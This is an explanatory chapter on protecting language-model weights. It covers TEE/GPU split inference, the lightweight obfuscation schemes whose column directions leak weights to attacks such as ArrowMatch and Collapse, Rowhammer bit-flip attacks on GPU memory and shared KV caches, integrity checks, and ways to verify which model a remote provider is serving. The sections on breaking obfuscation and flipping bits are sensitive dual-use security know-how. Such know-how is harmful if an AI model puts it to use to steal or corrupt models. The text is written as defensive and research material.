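TZ-LLM and similar systems bring the neural processor into the phone's protected area (the TEE), which only the phone's maker can arrange. Other designs leave the GPU or neural processor unprotected and give it only disguised weights. The TEE then needs little memory and no accelerator, although someone still has to install a program in it. The disguise has to hide the weights but take little computation to remove, and researchers have broken most of the low-computation disguises they have tested.

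### How the TEE and the processor share the work

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying an input matrix *X* by a weight matrix *W*. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, put these multiplications at about 66% of all operations. In another 25%, the model combines parts of the input with each other and uses no weights. The remaining steps make up less than 8%, so a TEE can handle them without an accelerator. A typical design repeats these steps for each weight matrix:

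1. The TEE turns *W* into a disguised matrix *W′* and puts it in ordinary memory.
2. The TEE masks the input *X* and sends it to the GPU.
3. The GPU multiplies the masked input by *W′* and returns the result.
4. The TEE removes the effect of both disguises, which leaves *XW*, and carries out the small steps before the next layer.

The TEE must mask the input because anyone who sees enough pairs of *X* and *XW* can find *W* by solving linear equations. It adds random noise *K*, so the GPU returns *XW′* + *KW′*. The noise doesn't depend on what the user asks, so the TEE can calculate *KW′* in advance and subtract it when the result arrives.

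Some systems prepare only a small, fixed set of noise patterns and combine them with new random coefficients for each request. This saves time but confines all the noise to a small part of the space of possible inputs. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack that uses this regularity to recover the secret column order in schemes such as TransLinkGuard.

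The split can save a lot of time. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reported that inference took 1.49 times as long with its scheme as without protection, compared with 112 times as long when run entirely inside the TEE.

### Why a full random mask saves no work

The most obvious way to disguise the weights is to add a matrix of random numbers, *R*, to the weight matrix *W*. The GPU then receives *W* + *R* and returns *XW* + *XR*. If the random numbers are uniformly distributed and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, as on a clock, this mask hides the weights perfectly, because every possible *W* is equally consistent with what the GPU receives.

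To recover *XW*, however, the TEE has to subtract *XR*. *R* is as large as *W*, so calculating *XR* takes as many multiplications as calculating *XW*, and the TEE can't do it in advance because *X* depends on the user. With the same amount of work, the TEE could calculate *XW* itself without the GPU. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, call the full mask self-defeating for this reason.

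Cheaper disguises have a simple structure that gives the TEE a shortcut. Zhou and colleagues found that several well-known schemes use only four kinds:

- **Reordering** shuffles the columns of *W*. The TEE puts the columns of the result back in order.
- **Scaling** multiplies each column by a secret number. The TEE divides each column of the result by the same number.
- **A sparse mask** changes only a few weights, so the TEE has few corrections to calculate.
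- **A low-rank mask** can change every weight, but the TEE builds it by multiplying two narrow matrices, *A* and *B*ᵀ. It then calculates (*XA*)*B*ᵀ, which is much quicker than multiplying *X* by a full matrix. The rank is the number of columns in *A*.

The savings are large even for a small layer. In BERT-Base, an older language model with 110 million weights, many weight matrices have 768 rows and 768 columns. For an input of 768 tokens, the TEE would need roughly this many multiplications or divisions to remove each disguise:

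| Disguise | Operations in the TEE |
|---|---|
| Full random mask | 453 million, the same as the original multiplication |
| Reordering | None, only moving data |
| Scaling | 0.6 million |
| Sparse mask on 1% of the weights | 4.5 million |
| Low-rank mask of rank 2 | 2.4 million |

### A worked example

Suppose *W* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The TEE swaps the columns, which gives rows (2, 1) and (4, 3). It then multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 3, and the GPU receives a matrix with rows (4, 3) and (8, 9).

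For the input *X* = (1, 1), the GPU adds up each column and returns (12, 12). The TEE divides the first number by 2 and the second by 3, which gives (6, 4), and swaps them to get (4, 6). This is the correct answer, because the columns of the original *W* add up to 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 4 = 6. (The example leaves out the mask on the input.)

The disguised matrix still reveals a lot, even though none of the four original weights is in its old place. In the original columns, (1, 3) and (2, 4), the lower number is 3 times and 2 times the upper one, respectively. The disguised columns, (4, 8) and (3, 9), have the same ratios in the opposite order. If each column is drawn as an arrow on a graph, scaling changes the arrow's length and reordering changes its position in the list, but neither changes its direction.

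Those directions help an attacker because many private models begin as public ones. To save money, a company often takes an open model and fine-tunes it, or continues training it on its own data. Fine-tuning usually changes each column's direction only slightly. If the public model had the columns (1, 2.9) and (2, 4.1), with ratios of 2.9 and 2.05, an attacker could easily match each disguised column to the public column it came from. Real columns have hundreds of entries, and unrelated columns of that length are almost at right angles, so false matches are rare.

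Both kinds of mask also leave the columns' directions largely visible. A sparse mask changes so few entries that a column barely turns. A low-rank mask can turn a column a long way, but only within a few dimensions. In three-dimensional space, a mask that moved the tips of arrows only up or down would leave their shadows on the floor unchanged. Similarly, a rank-2 mask on columns with 768 entries leaves 766 dimensions unchanged.

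### From partitioned models to ArrowCloak

Early designs often did not disguise the layers they left outside the TEE. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that DarkneTZ, for example, kept some layers in the TEE and left the others completely unprotected. Later designs disguised the exposed layers, but often with only one of the four methods. TransLinkGuard reordered columns, Soter scaled them, and NNSplitter changed about 0.002% of the weights.

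TEESlice avoids the need to disguise private weights. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) observes that earlier developers fine-tuned a public model before choosing which parts to protect. By then, the private data may have influenced every layer. With TEESlice, the developer leaves the public model unchanged and trains small extra layers, called slices, on the private data. The GPU runs the public model while the slices stay in the TEE. *TEESlice* (2024) explains that training also removes slices the model can do without, because the TEE has little room.

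An attacker who reads the GPU's memory therefore finds only weights that anyone can download. But this works only if the secret fits into a few small layers, so it doesn't suit a company that wants to hide an entire model it trained itself. The extra training can also change the model's accuracy. In tests by Mao and colleagues, TEESlice scored 93.45% on one image task, compared with 95.27% for the original ResNet-18 model, although another model's accuracy improved. Passing data between the slices and the GPU also takes time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AegisGuard*, consider the delay excessive when all the private layers of a large model are in the TEE, and move the less sensitive ones to the GPU.

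*Game of Arrows* showed that lightweight disguises protect the weights poorly. Wang and colleagues reviewed existing schemes and found that all the lightweight ones preserved column directions. Their attack, ArrowMatch, used these directions and a small amount of data from the running model to build a surrogate. They compared it with a black-box surrogate, trained from the public model and the same kind of data but without the disguised weights. ArrowMatch did 1.67 times as well as the black-box surrogate, compared with 1.70 times for an attacker who had the unprotected weights.

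Wang and colleagues then proposed ArrowCloak, which changes the columns' directions before shuffling them. If *w* is a column of the original matrix, the GPU receives *pw* + *qv*, where *p* and *q* are secret numbers that differ for each column and *v* is a secret column that all of them share. The TEE can remove the mask with little computation because it calculates *Xv* once and subtracts multiples of it. In their tests, ArrowMatch did only about 10% better against ArrowCloak than against a model wholly inside the TEE. ArrowCloak also ran 2.83 times as fast as the fully protected model.

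The shared column *v* makes this mask low-rank (rank 1), and *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) broke it. The attack estimates the part of the space that the mask occupies and compares what lies outside it with the public model. Unlike ArrowMatch, it doesn't need to query the running model. On three classification models, the reconstructed versions gave the same answer as the originals for 94.39% to 99.54% of inputs.

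Liu and colleagues also tested whether a higher rank would help, using BERT-base to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The reconstructed model still agreed with the original on 95.53% of inputs at rank 64, but on only 48.05% at rank 512, about what random guessing would give. However, removing a rank-512 mask from a square layer with 768 columns takes a third more multiplications than computing the original layer, so a mask strong enough to stop this attack loses the computational advantage of a low-rank mask.

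### Resisting attacks and proving security

ArrowCloak had seemed to have a theoretical argument behind it as well as good test results. Wang and colleagues argued that recovering the weights amounted to solving Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that cryptographers believe is very hard. In LWE, an attacker must find a secret *s* given a table of random numbers *A* and the result of *As* + *e*, where *e* consists of small random errors and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit. ML-KEM, the quantum-resistant key exchange described earlier, relies on a variant of this problem.

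A proof based on LWE has to show that anyone who could recover the weights efficiently could also solve LWE efficiently. If LWE is as hard as cryptographers believe, recovering the weights is hard too, even with methods that nobody has invented yet. Wang and colleagues argued in the other direction, by rewriting ArrowCloak's equation to look like LWE. That doesn't make the equation hard to solve, because some instances of a hard problem are easy. For example, 15 is easy to factor, although factoring large numbers is hard.

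Liu and colleagues found two further gaps. LWE requires a uniformly random table and independent errors, whereas in ArrowCloak both depend on the same private weights. Converting the weights to whole numbers also adds a scale factor to one side of the equation, so the two sides no longer match. According to Liu and colleagues, *MOSAIC*, a July 2026 preprint by another group, had pointed out a flaw in the argument but hadn't tested whether anyone could recover a model.

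Liu and colleagues needed a separate attack to show that ArrowCloak was breakable, because a scheme can be secure even if the argument for its security is flawed. Without a valid proof, the evidence for ArrowCloak's security was its resistance to the attacks that its designers had tried. Such evidence becomes stronger as more people try and fail to break a scheme, but most of these schemes are only a few years old. Even a valid proof covers only the attacker it describes, and not, for example, one who exploits a flaw in the TEE's program.

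### The Collapse study

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues proved that any sequence of the four lightweight disguises, however long, is equivalent to adding one sparse mask and one low-rank mask, then scaling and reordering the columns once. For instance, shuffling columns ten times is the same as shuffling them once in a different way. A developer therefore can't avoid the weaknesses of the four methods by adding more layers. Their attack, Collapse, targets this general form, so it also works on schemes that use only some of the four.

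The attacker in the study owns the device and can record everything that passes between the TEE and the GPU. He can identify the public model that the private one was based on, and can query the private model to obtain labelled examples amounting to at most 1% of the original training data. He can't read the TEE's memory or interfere with the calculation, and the study excludes side channels.

Zhou and colleagues tested five published schemes (NNSplitter, LoRO, TSQP, TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak) and the combination of all four disguises. They used four models on tasks such as classifying images and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows the accuracy of the surrogates, averaged over each model's tasks:

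| Model | Weights | Black-box reference | Surrogate from ArrowCloak | Surrogate from all four disguises | Attacker with the unprotected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base (images) | 86 million | 68.4% | 89.8% | 90.6% | 90.4% |
| BERT-Base | 110 million | 55.8% | 88.9% | 89.0% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 490 million | 59.9% | 89.7% | 88.5% | 90.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.54 billion | 69.8% | 92.5% | 92.1% | 93.9% |

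In all 60 combinations of model, task and scheme, the surrogate scored less than 3 percentage points below the result with unprotected weights. The disguises did stop a thief who used the disguised weights unchanged, which gave only about 40% accuracy on average. The LoRO paper reported that model stealing did slightly worse against its scheme than the black-box reference, but Collapse reached 90.6% on average against it.

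Changing the masks regularly, as several designs do as a precaution, can help an attacker. Each change gives the attacker another masked version of the same weights, and the differences between versions make it easier to separate the weights from the masks.

The black-box references are surprisingly low. On the film-review task, the reference for Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 51.17%, barely better than random guessing, although 1% of the data is about 670 labelled reviews. A better-trained imitation would probably have scored higher, so the attacker may have gained less from the disguised weights than the study suggests. That doesn't affect the more important comparison, in which the surrogates nearly matched the unprotected models. Zhou and colleagues ran each combination only once, but the gaps are too large and consistent to be due to chance. They didn't test models that write text, like the one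 in the company's phone app.

The danger to the company also depends on whether it started from a public model. ArrowMatch and Collapse target models like a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B. Neither would work as described on a model trained from scratch, because the attacker would have no public weights for comparison. Training from scratch doesn't make the disguises safe, though, because the company might later publish a related model, or an earlier version might leak.

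### Mixing the columns

Zhou and colleagues proposed an extended scheme that addresses the cause of the leak by combining columns. In the example matrix, the TEE can replace the columns (1, 3) and (2, 4) with their sum, (3, 7), and with the first column plus twice the second, (5, 11). The ratios are now about 2.3 and 2.2, and neither matches the ratio of an original column. For the input (1, 1), the GPU returns (10, 16). The TEE subtracts 10 from 16 to get 6, then subtracts 6 from 10 to get 4, which again gives the correct answer of (4, 6).

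In the full scheme, the TEE blends pairs of columns chosen secretly from the whole matrix and does the same with the rows. It also keeps the sparse and low-rank masks. Each blend involves only two columns, so undoing it still takes little computation.

Against this scheme, Collapse's average accuracy fell to 62.2%, within a fraction of a point of the black-box reference. But for Qwen2.5-0.5B on film reviews, the surrogate scored 66.94%, almost 16 points above its reference, so the disguised weights may still have helped. The published results leave out one of the ten combinations of model and task.

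Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the main caveat, which is that they tested the scheme only against the existing version of Collapse and didn't adapt the attack to the new disguise. They also claim no formal guarantee. ArrowCloak was in the same position in 2025, when it resisted an attack designed for older schemes.

In the prototype, the GPU did most of the arithmetic but accounted for little of the running time. Running one of BERT-Base's twelve blocks took 903 milliseconds. The GPU's calculations took only about 5 milliseconds of this, while transferring data took 312 and recovering the results in the TEE took 447. A production version would be faster than this Python prototype, but it would still have to exchange data with the TEE many times for every token. In *SLIM*, a newer defence, Wang, Guan and colleagues say existing schemes are either secure but slow, because they exchange data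 with the TEE frequently, or fast but insecure.

### Amulet and MirageNet

Amulet, which Mao and colleagues published in December 2025, uses the TEE only at the beginning and end of each inference. This lets it use full masks, with random numbers in every position, without having to remove them after each layer. The TEE disguises a weight matrix *W* as *Q*₀⁻¹*WQ*₁ and the input *X* as *PXQ*₀. When the GPU multiplies the two, *Q*₀ and its inverse cancel, which leaves *PXWQ*₁. The next layer's weights begin with *Q*₁⁻¹, so *Q*₁ cancels in the same way, and the TEE removes only the final mask.

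Activation functions are harder because they have to process each number separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, and it gives the wrong result if a mask has mixed the numbers together. Amulet temporarily turns the mixture into a shuffled list of the numbers multiplied by random positive factors. These factors don't change any number's sign, so the GPU can apply ReLU and then restore the mixture.

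This extra work made inference 2.8 to 4.8 times as slow as on an unprotected GPU, but still 8 to 9 times as fast as running everything in the TEE. The TEE must also prepare new masks for each inference, which took 0.72 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2, an older language model. A device can do this while idle, but if a chatbot needed new masks for every token, a 100-token answer would need 72 seconds of preparation.

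Mao and colleagues give proofs that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. The proofs assume that the TEE chooses its masks uniformly from all invertible matrices, those whose effect another matrix can undo. This is impossible with real numbers, just as nobody can pick a number uniformly from an endless line. In the actual design, the TEE picks each entry between −1 and 1, which the proofs don't cover. The proofs also assume that the masks are independent, but the input and output weights of an attention block have to share one. Multiplying by a mask can't hide a matrix of zeros, which stays zero. Real weights aren't all zero, but the example shows that a claim of no leakage needs conditions on the weights as well.

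None of this is an attack on Amulet. The Amulet paper compares the statistics of the weights before and after masking, but it doesn't measure how well an attacker's surrogate would perform. The Collapse study doesn't answer that question either, because it doesn't mention Amulet and leaves out full masks as too computationally demanding to remove after every layer.

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) presents ConvShatter, a scheme for convolutional networks, which are mostly used for images. These networks store their weights in kernels, small grids that slide across the image. ConvShatter subtracts a secret combination of random kernels from each real one, adds decoys and shuffles everything. The GPU processes all the kernels, and the TEE uses the secret combination to restore the correct results. The system ran at about 71% of the speed of a baseline that also used a TEE and a GPU,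 compared with 56% for GroupCover, an older scheme that mixes groups of weights.

The evidence for its security is entirely experimental. An attacker using the disguised weights did 0.56 times as well as the black-box reference, compared with 2.6 times without protection. An attacker could ignore the disguised weights and match the reference, so a figure below 1 is no safer than 1. The preprint looks unfinished, since its abstract still contains a note to replace a performance figure with the real value.

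The Collapse study doesn't cover MirageNet either. In ConvShatter's efficient version, the TEE subtracts the same combination from every kernel in a layer. This is a mask of rank 1, like ArrowCloak's, so ConvShatter is worth testing against the newer attacks, although those attacks might need changes to handle the decoys and the shuffling inside each kernel. Zheng and colleagues leave attention blocks to future work. Language models need these blocks, so the company couldn't use ConvShatter for its phone model.

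## How can tampering with a running model be detected?

An attacker who can't read a model's weights may still be able to change them. The signature checks described earlier detect changes made before the check, but someone can alter the weights afterwards, on disk or in memory. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company can also replace it with a cheaper one without telling customers.

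### Checking each block read from disk

A server that reads the whole model at startup is safe if it loads the same bytes it hashed, but a phone app may leave part of the model in storage. The operating system reads pieces of the file when the app needs them, drops them when memory runs short, and reads them again later. An attacker can change the file between two reads.

A single digest of the whole file is little use here, because the phone would have to read the entire file to check one piece. It works well when a machine needs the complete file anyway. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a language model on scattered computers, each of which assembled a full copy of the weights and checked its SHA-256 digest before using the weights.

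To check pieces separately, the company can build a tree of digests, also called a Merkle tree. Linux offers this for whole disks under the name dm-verity, and Android uses it to protect its system software. For the 140 GB model, the company would build the tree like this:

1. It divides the file into about 34.2 million blocks of 4 KiB and computes the 32-byte digest of each.
2. It packs the digests into nodes. A node holds 128 digests, so it is also 4 KiB, and the first level needs 267,029 nodes.
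3. It hashes those nodes and packs their digests in the same way. This gives 2,087 nodes at the second level, 17 at the third and one at the fourth.
4. It hashes the last node to get the root digest, and signs it.

When the server reads a block, it compares the block's digest with the one in the tree, then checks each node above it up to the signed root. This requires hashing five 4 KiB pieces, which takes about 10 microseconds at 2 GB per second. The server can keep checked nodes in memory, so most reads need only one digest. The tree adds 1.1 GB, or 0.8% of the model's size.

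If an attacker changes a block or swaps two of them, the server can identify the wrong blocks and replace only those. Someone with the data key can forge the authentication tags on encrypted chunks, but not the signed tree. However, the tree protects only data read from the disk, and a person with full control of the machine can switch the check off.

### What one flipped bit can do

In the 16-bit format FP16, a number has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. The weight 0.5 is stored as 0 01110 0000000000. The exponent bits represent 14, and the format subtracts 15, so the value is 2⁻¹. If the first exponent bit flips, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Most weights are smaller than 1 and have a 0 in that position, so the same flip normally makes them 65,536 times as large, and one such weight can dominate its layer's output.

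A Rowhammer attack can change a model's weights without writing to them. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows of cells. Opening one row many thousands of times in quick succession makes charge leak from nearby rows, which flips some of their bits. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated the first such attack on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. The attacker shares the card with the victim, finds vulnerable bits in their own memory, and then frees that memory so that the victim's model occupies it.

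The researchers found eight bits they could flip, two of which lined up with the first exponent bit of FP16 weights. They tried 50 positions for each of five image classifiers and reported the worst result. On average, eight attempts with one of the two bits were enough to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy. Flips in the fraction bits had almost no effect.

*GPUBreach* (2026) used Rowhammer on the same type of card to take control of all its memory, then changed a single instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. The weights stayed intact, so checking them alone would not have detected the change.

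| Classifier | Accuracy before | After one flipped weight bit | After one changed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| VGG16 | 72.2% | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| ResNet50 | 80.3% | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.2% | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.9% | 0.04% | 0.10% |

These models choose among 1,000 categories, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. An owner would quickly notice such a large drop in accuracy. A smaller change would be harder to spot, but these tests looked for the greatest damage. They also didn't include language models.

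### Error-correcting memory and GPUThor

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits that let the GPU repair one flipped bit in a small group and detect two. On the A6000, ECC takes up about 6% of the memory, or 3 GB. Lin and colleagues found that it reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slowed machine learning programs by 3 to 10%. ECC stopped their attack, and NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence.

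ECC no longer seems sufficient. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) presents a way to open the critical rows far more often. With ECC off, the attack flipped 72,000 to 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four types of workstation card, compared with 16 in *GPUHammer*. At that rate, two or three flips sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes, which is more than ECC can repair. With ECC on, the A6000 crashed about once an hour. One triple flip got through because ECC treated it as a single flip and changed the wrong bit. The attack also used such errors to gain full control of the host computer.

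The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the attack achieves this on all four cards with ECC on. However, the researchers could turn on ECC only on the A6000, because they rented the other cards from a cloud provider that didn't allow it. NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August, and the exploit code is due on 15 November. According to OSG (2026), which sends security advice to research computing sites, the attack has no CVE number, the identifier that many security tools search for.

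*GPUHammer* produced no bit flips on the GPUs with HBM that it tested. The H100 and B200 use HBM, so the hospital's server is not known to be vulnerable. *GPUHammer* also needs the attacker to share a GPU with the victim, which confidential mode prevents by giving the whole GPU to one virtual machine.

### Detecting changes in memory

**Periodic digests** are the simplest check. *FATCAT* (2026), a study of hardware faults in AI-controlled robots, suggests hashing the weights in memory at set intervals or when the system is idle, and comparing the results with digests in secure storage. Checking before every run would be too slow for a large model, since one processor core needs 70 seconds to hash 140 GB. If the server checks every ten minutes, it may give altered answers for ten minutes or more before anyone knows. *FATCAT* also proposes checking only the layers most important for safety,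 which is faster but misses changes elsewhere.

**Per-layer checksums** can detect a change during the calculation it affects. For example, the matrix used earlier has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Before deployment, the company adds up each row to get 3 and 7. For the input (1, 1), the correct output is (4, 6), which adds up to 10. Multiplying the input by the row sums gives the same total, 1 × 3 + 1 × 7 = 10. If an attacker changes the 4 in the matrix to 5, the output becomes (4, 7), which adds up to 11 and no longer matches the 10 calculated from the row sums.

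An attacker who can choose his changes can get around this. If he changes the second row to (4, 3), the output is (5, 5), which still adds up to 10. The company can prevent this by giving each column a secret multiplier. With multipliers of 1 and 5, the genuine output gives 4 + 30 = 34 and the altered one gives 5 + 25 = 30.

The company has to calculate these sums from the genuine weights. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) describes a variant that adds up the inputs and multiplies the total by the weights in memory. This detects mistakes in the multiplication, but not weights that changed beforehand, because both sides of the comparison use the altered weights. According to the paper, checking every layer would require extra memory access, which is already the bottleneck in language models, and engineers would have to modify many GPU programs. The paper therefore protects only selected layers,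 and it estimates the savings from the number of arithmetic operations, not from measured time.

Checksums also need some tolerance, because computers round their results. If the tolerance is too small, rounding causes false alarms, but if it is too large, an attacker can hide small changes.

**Hardware memory integrity** checks the weights on their way from memory to the processor. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that lets the chip begin computing after a quick preliminary check but holds back the results until a full check succeeds. The design stores the data for the quick checks in the least significant bits of the compressed weights, so they need little extra space. In tests of the circuit design with a 500-million-weight model, the method added 0.41% to the running time, compared with 1.95% for a more conventional method. Qi and colleagues didn't build a chip,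 so the company can't buy this protection.

| Method | Delay before detection | Overhead | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic digests | Up to the interval plus the time for the check | 70 seconds of one core's time for 140 GB | Answers given between checks |
| Per-layer checksums | Within the same calculation | Extra memory access; no measured time | Changes smaller than the tolerance |
| Hardware memory integrity | Before the results leave the chip | 0.41% more time in a small test | Needs a new chip |

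None of these methods helps if the attacker can replace the program that performs the check or the reference values it uses. A check on the weights also misses other important data. For example, serving software stores intermediate results for text that many requests share, such as the standard instructions at the start of every conversation. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, used software to flip bits in these stored results. For 13 of the 16 bit positions, the model's text was almost always still fluent but often differed from what it wrote without the change. The errors continued for as long as the server reused the altered data.

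Their remedy is to store a SHA-256 digest with each block of results and check it before every reuse. In a test, it detected all 120 bit flips and caused no false alarms in 3,000 normal requests. They measured no slowdown, but they tested only one request at a time, on a computer whose CPU and GPU share memory. An ordinary server would have to copy about 2.25 MiB from the GPU for every check. A bit can still flip in the short time between the check and the calculation. The developers of vLLM, the serving software in the study, declined the patch because they didn't consider the attack plausible in current deployments.

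### Is a remote provider running the promised model?

Suppose a customer pays a reseller for access to the company's 70-billion-weight model. The reseller could save money by running a smaller one, and the customer can't hash the weights to check because they are on the reseller's server. The customer can check which model is running in three other ways, each of which requires trust in something different.

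### Comparing outputs

The customer can send the model chosen inputs and compare its answers with those of the genuine model. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) does this for image classifiers, using generated images close to the boundary between two categories, where even a small change to a model is likely to change its answer. An independent server that everyone trusts keeps a copy of the genuine model and supplies the images and the correct answers. One wrong answer means the model has changed. The method detected every altered model with fewer than ten queries, and the images looked ordinary enough that a dishonest provider couldn't easily recognise the test.

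Language models are harder to check this way because an honest provider may give different answers to the same question. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists several legitimate causes, including the serving software, the hidden instructions and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. An audit that compares the provider with a single reference setup can mistake a difference in any of these for a different model.

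Rounding causes differences even when all the settings match. In FP16, 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048, because the format can't represent 2,049. Adding another 1 still gives 2,048. But if the computer adds the two 1s first, it gets 2,048 + 2 = 2,050. GPUs may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they are processing. The tiny differences can change one word, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

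*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often its audit raised an alarm:

| What the provider did | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Replaced the model for every request | 78% |
| Changed the temperature slightly | 8% |
| Changed the temperature a lot | 30% |
| Set the temperature to zero | 60% |
| Changed how much the model reasons before answering | 61% |

The last two changes are also honest, but they triggered the alarm almost as often as a real replacement. The paper instead emphasises the contrast between 78% and 8%. Even an 8% false alarm rate is a problem if most providers are honest. Suppose 10 of 100 providers replace the model and the other 90 use a slightly different temperature. The audit would flag about 8 of the dishonest providers and 7 of the honest ones, so nearly half of the accusations would be wrong.

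A provider can also replace the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* calls this the hard case, because the provider saves money while most answers still come from the real model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that a provider can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* lists quantisation (storing each weight in fewer bits) as one way a provider can cheat. But if a test flags an 8-bit version of a model, whether that is a false alarm depends on what the provider promised.

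The auditor also needs a reference for comparison. *API-TAIL* requires the genuine weights, so outsiders cannot use it to audit a closed model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to avoid this requirement by using the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services provide. It warns that methods based only on outputs or writing style are often easy to defeat.

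### Attesting the serving machine

The reseller's server can instead attest to the software and model it has loaded. This check covers the files rather than the model's answers, so rounding and temperature don't cause false alarms. If an honest reseller quantises the model, the check still fails until the customer approves the new version.

In *ASCEND-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) built a system in which a Huawei AI processor checks the model and the sequence of operations before it starts. The customer has to trust only that processor, not the rest of the server. The researchers tested models with up to 13 billion weights and measured a slowdown of 0.91% for a very small model and 0.028% for one with 8 billion weights.

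The customer's encrypted connection has to end inside the attested machine. Otherwise, the reseller could have one server attested and answer from another. Attestation fails if someone steals the chip's signing key, as researchers have done with some server processors. It also doesn't detect bits that flip after the check.

### Proving the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets a customer detect tampering without trusting the hardware that runs the model. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a mathematical proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the customer's input. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation.

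Proof systems build on the idea behind the secret multipliers in the checksum example. If any output is wrong, a randomly chosen combination of the outputs is very unlikely to be correct, so the customer can check a few combinations instead of every number. A complete proof system applies this kind of check to the whole model and adds cryptography to hide the weights.

The customer still needs to know that the commitment belongs to the promised model, for example because the company signed the commitment. The proof also covers a particular version of the model's arithmetic, because proof systems work with whole numbers and the provider has to convert the model and round its results in a fixed way. A proven answer may therefore differ slightly from one computed on an ordinary GPU, even if nobody cheated.

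The main obstacle is computing time. *zkLLM*, a system published in 2024, took almost 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, though later systems may be faster. The customer could reduce the computing time by requesting proofs of only a few answers, chosen at random after the provider has committed to all of them. If the provider replaced the model for 5% of requests, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching it. At 15 minutes each, these proofs would still take 15 hours of computing.

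| | Comparing outputs | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer trusts | The reference model or its answers | The chip and its maker | The cryptography and the published commitment |
| Model size | Image classifiers in *PublicCheck*; *API-TAIL* gives a language model with 27 billion weights as an example | Up to 13 billion weights in *ASCEND-CC* | Up to 13 billion weights in *zkLLM* |
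| Cost | Fewer than ten queries for a classifier, many more for a language model | Less than 1% slower | Minutes for each proof |
| False alarms | Common after honest changes in settings | Only if the approved list is out of date | None if the provider uses the agreed rounding |

Attestation is the most practical of the three methods for the reseller's customer. Comparing outputs is still worthwhile when the reseller offers nothing better, but a single alarm isn't enough evidence to accuse anyone of tampering.

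### What to do when a check fails

If a file fails its check, the program should refuse to load it and get a verified copy. With a tree of digests, it needs to download only the damaged blocks. Sometimes a newer version is a better replacement than the same file. In *INTELLECT-2*, machines discarded a damaged set of weights and moved on to the next version, because the old one would probably have been out of date by the time they downloaded it again.

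If the weights change in memory, the server should stop answering and reload them from a verified file. It should also record the time of the last successful check, because every answer since then is suspect. Intermediate results are easier to replace. Yamamoto and Matsuura's system deletes the altered block and recalculates it from the weights.

Reloading the model corrects the flipped bit, but the attacker can flip it again, so the operator needs to be alerted even when the server repairs itself. Lin and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden rise in ECC-corrected errors, although the A6000's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

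Automatic shutdowns also let an attacker interrupt the service. Each error that ECC detects but can't repair forces the A6000 to restart, and restoring a cloud server takes about 20 minutes. Lin and colleagues estimate that roughly one such error an hour would make the server unavailable for about 5.5 hours a day. After repeated failures, the operator should move the model to another GPU and find out who was sharing the first one.

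A customer of a remote provider can't reload anything. If attestation fails, the customer's software should send no data. If an output test fails, the customer should first ask whether the provider changed its settings, then repeat the test with the same settings.

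## If the weights were never readable, could the model still be copied?

The methods described so far either decrypt the weights somewhere or disguise them in a way an attacker may be able to reverse. In principle, three cryptographic methods let someone run a model and learn only its answers. Homomorphic encryption computes on encrypted data, multi-party computation splits the work between machines that can't read the model on their own, and program obfuscation turns the model into a program that nobody can reverse-engineer. But users still need to read the answers, and a competitor can train a surrogate model on them.

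### A weighted sum with encrypted weights

Unlike AES, homomorphic encryption preserves the arithmetical relations between numbers. Suppose a tiny model has the weights 3 and 5, and the company's secret key is 1,009. The company encrypts each weight by adding a random multiple of the key:

- 3 + 27 × 1,009 = 27,246
- 5 + 14 × 1,009 = 14,131

A phone receives only the two large numbers. For the input (2, 4), it calculates 2 × 27,246 + 4 × 14,131 = 111,016. The company divides this by 1,009 and keeps the remainder, 26, which is the correct answer because 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26.

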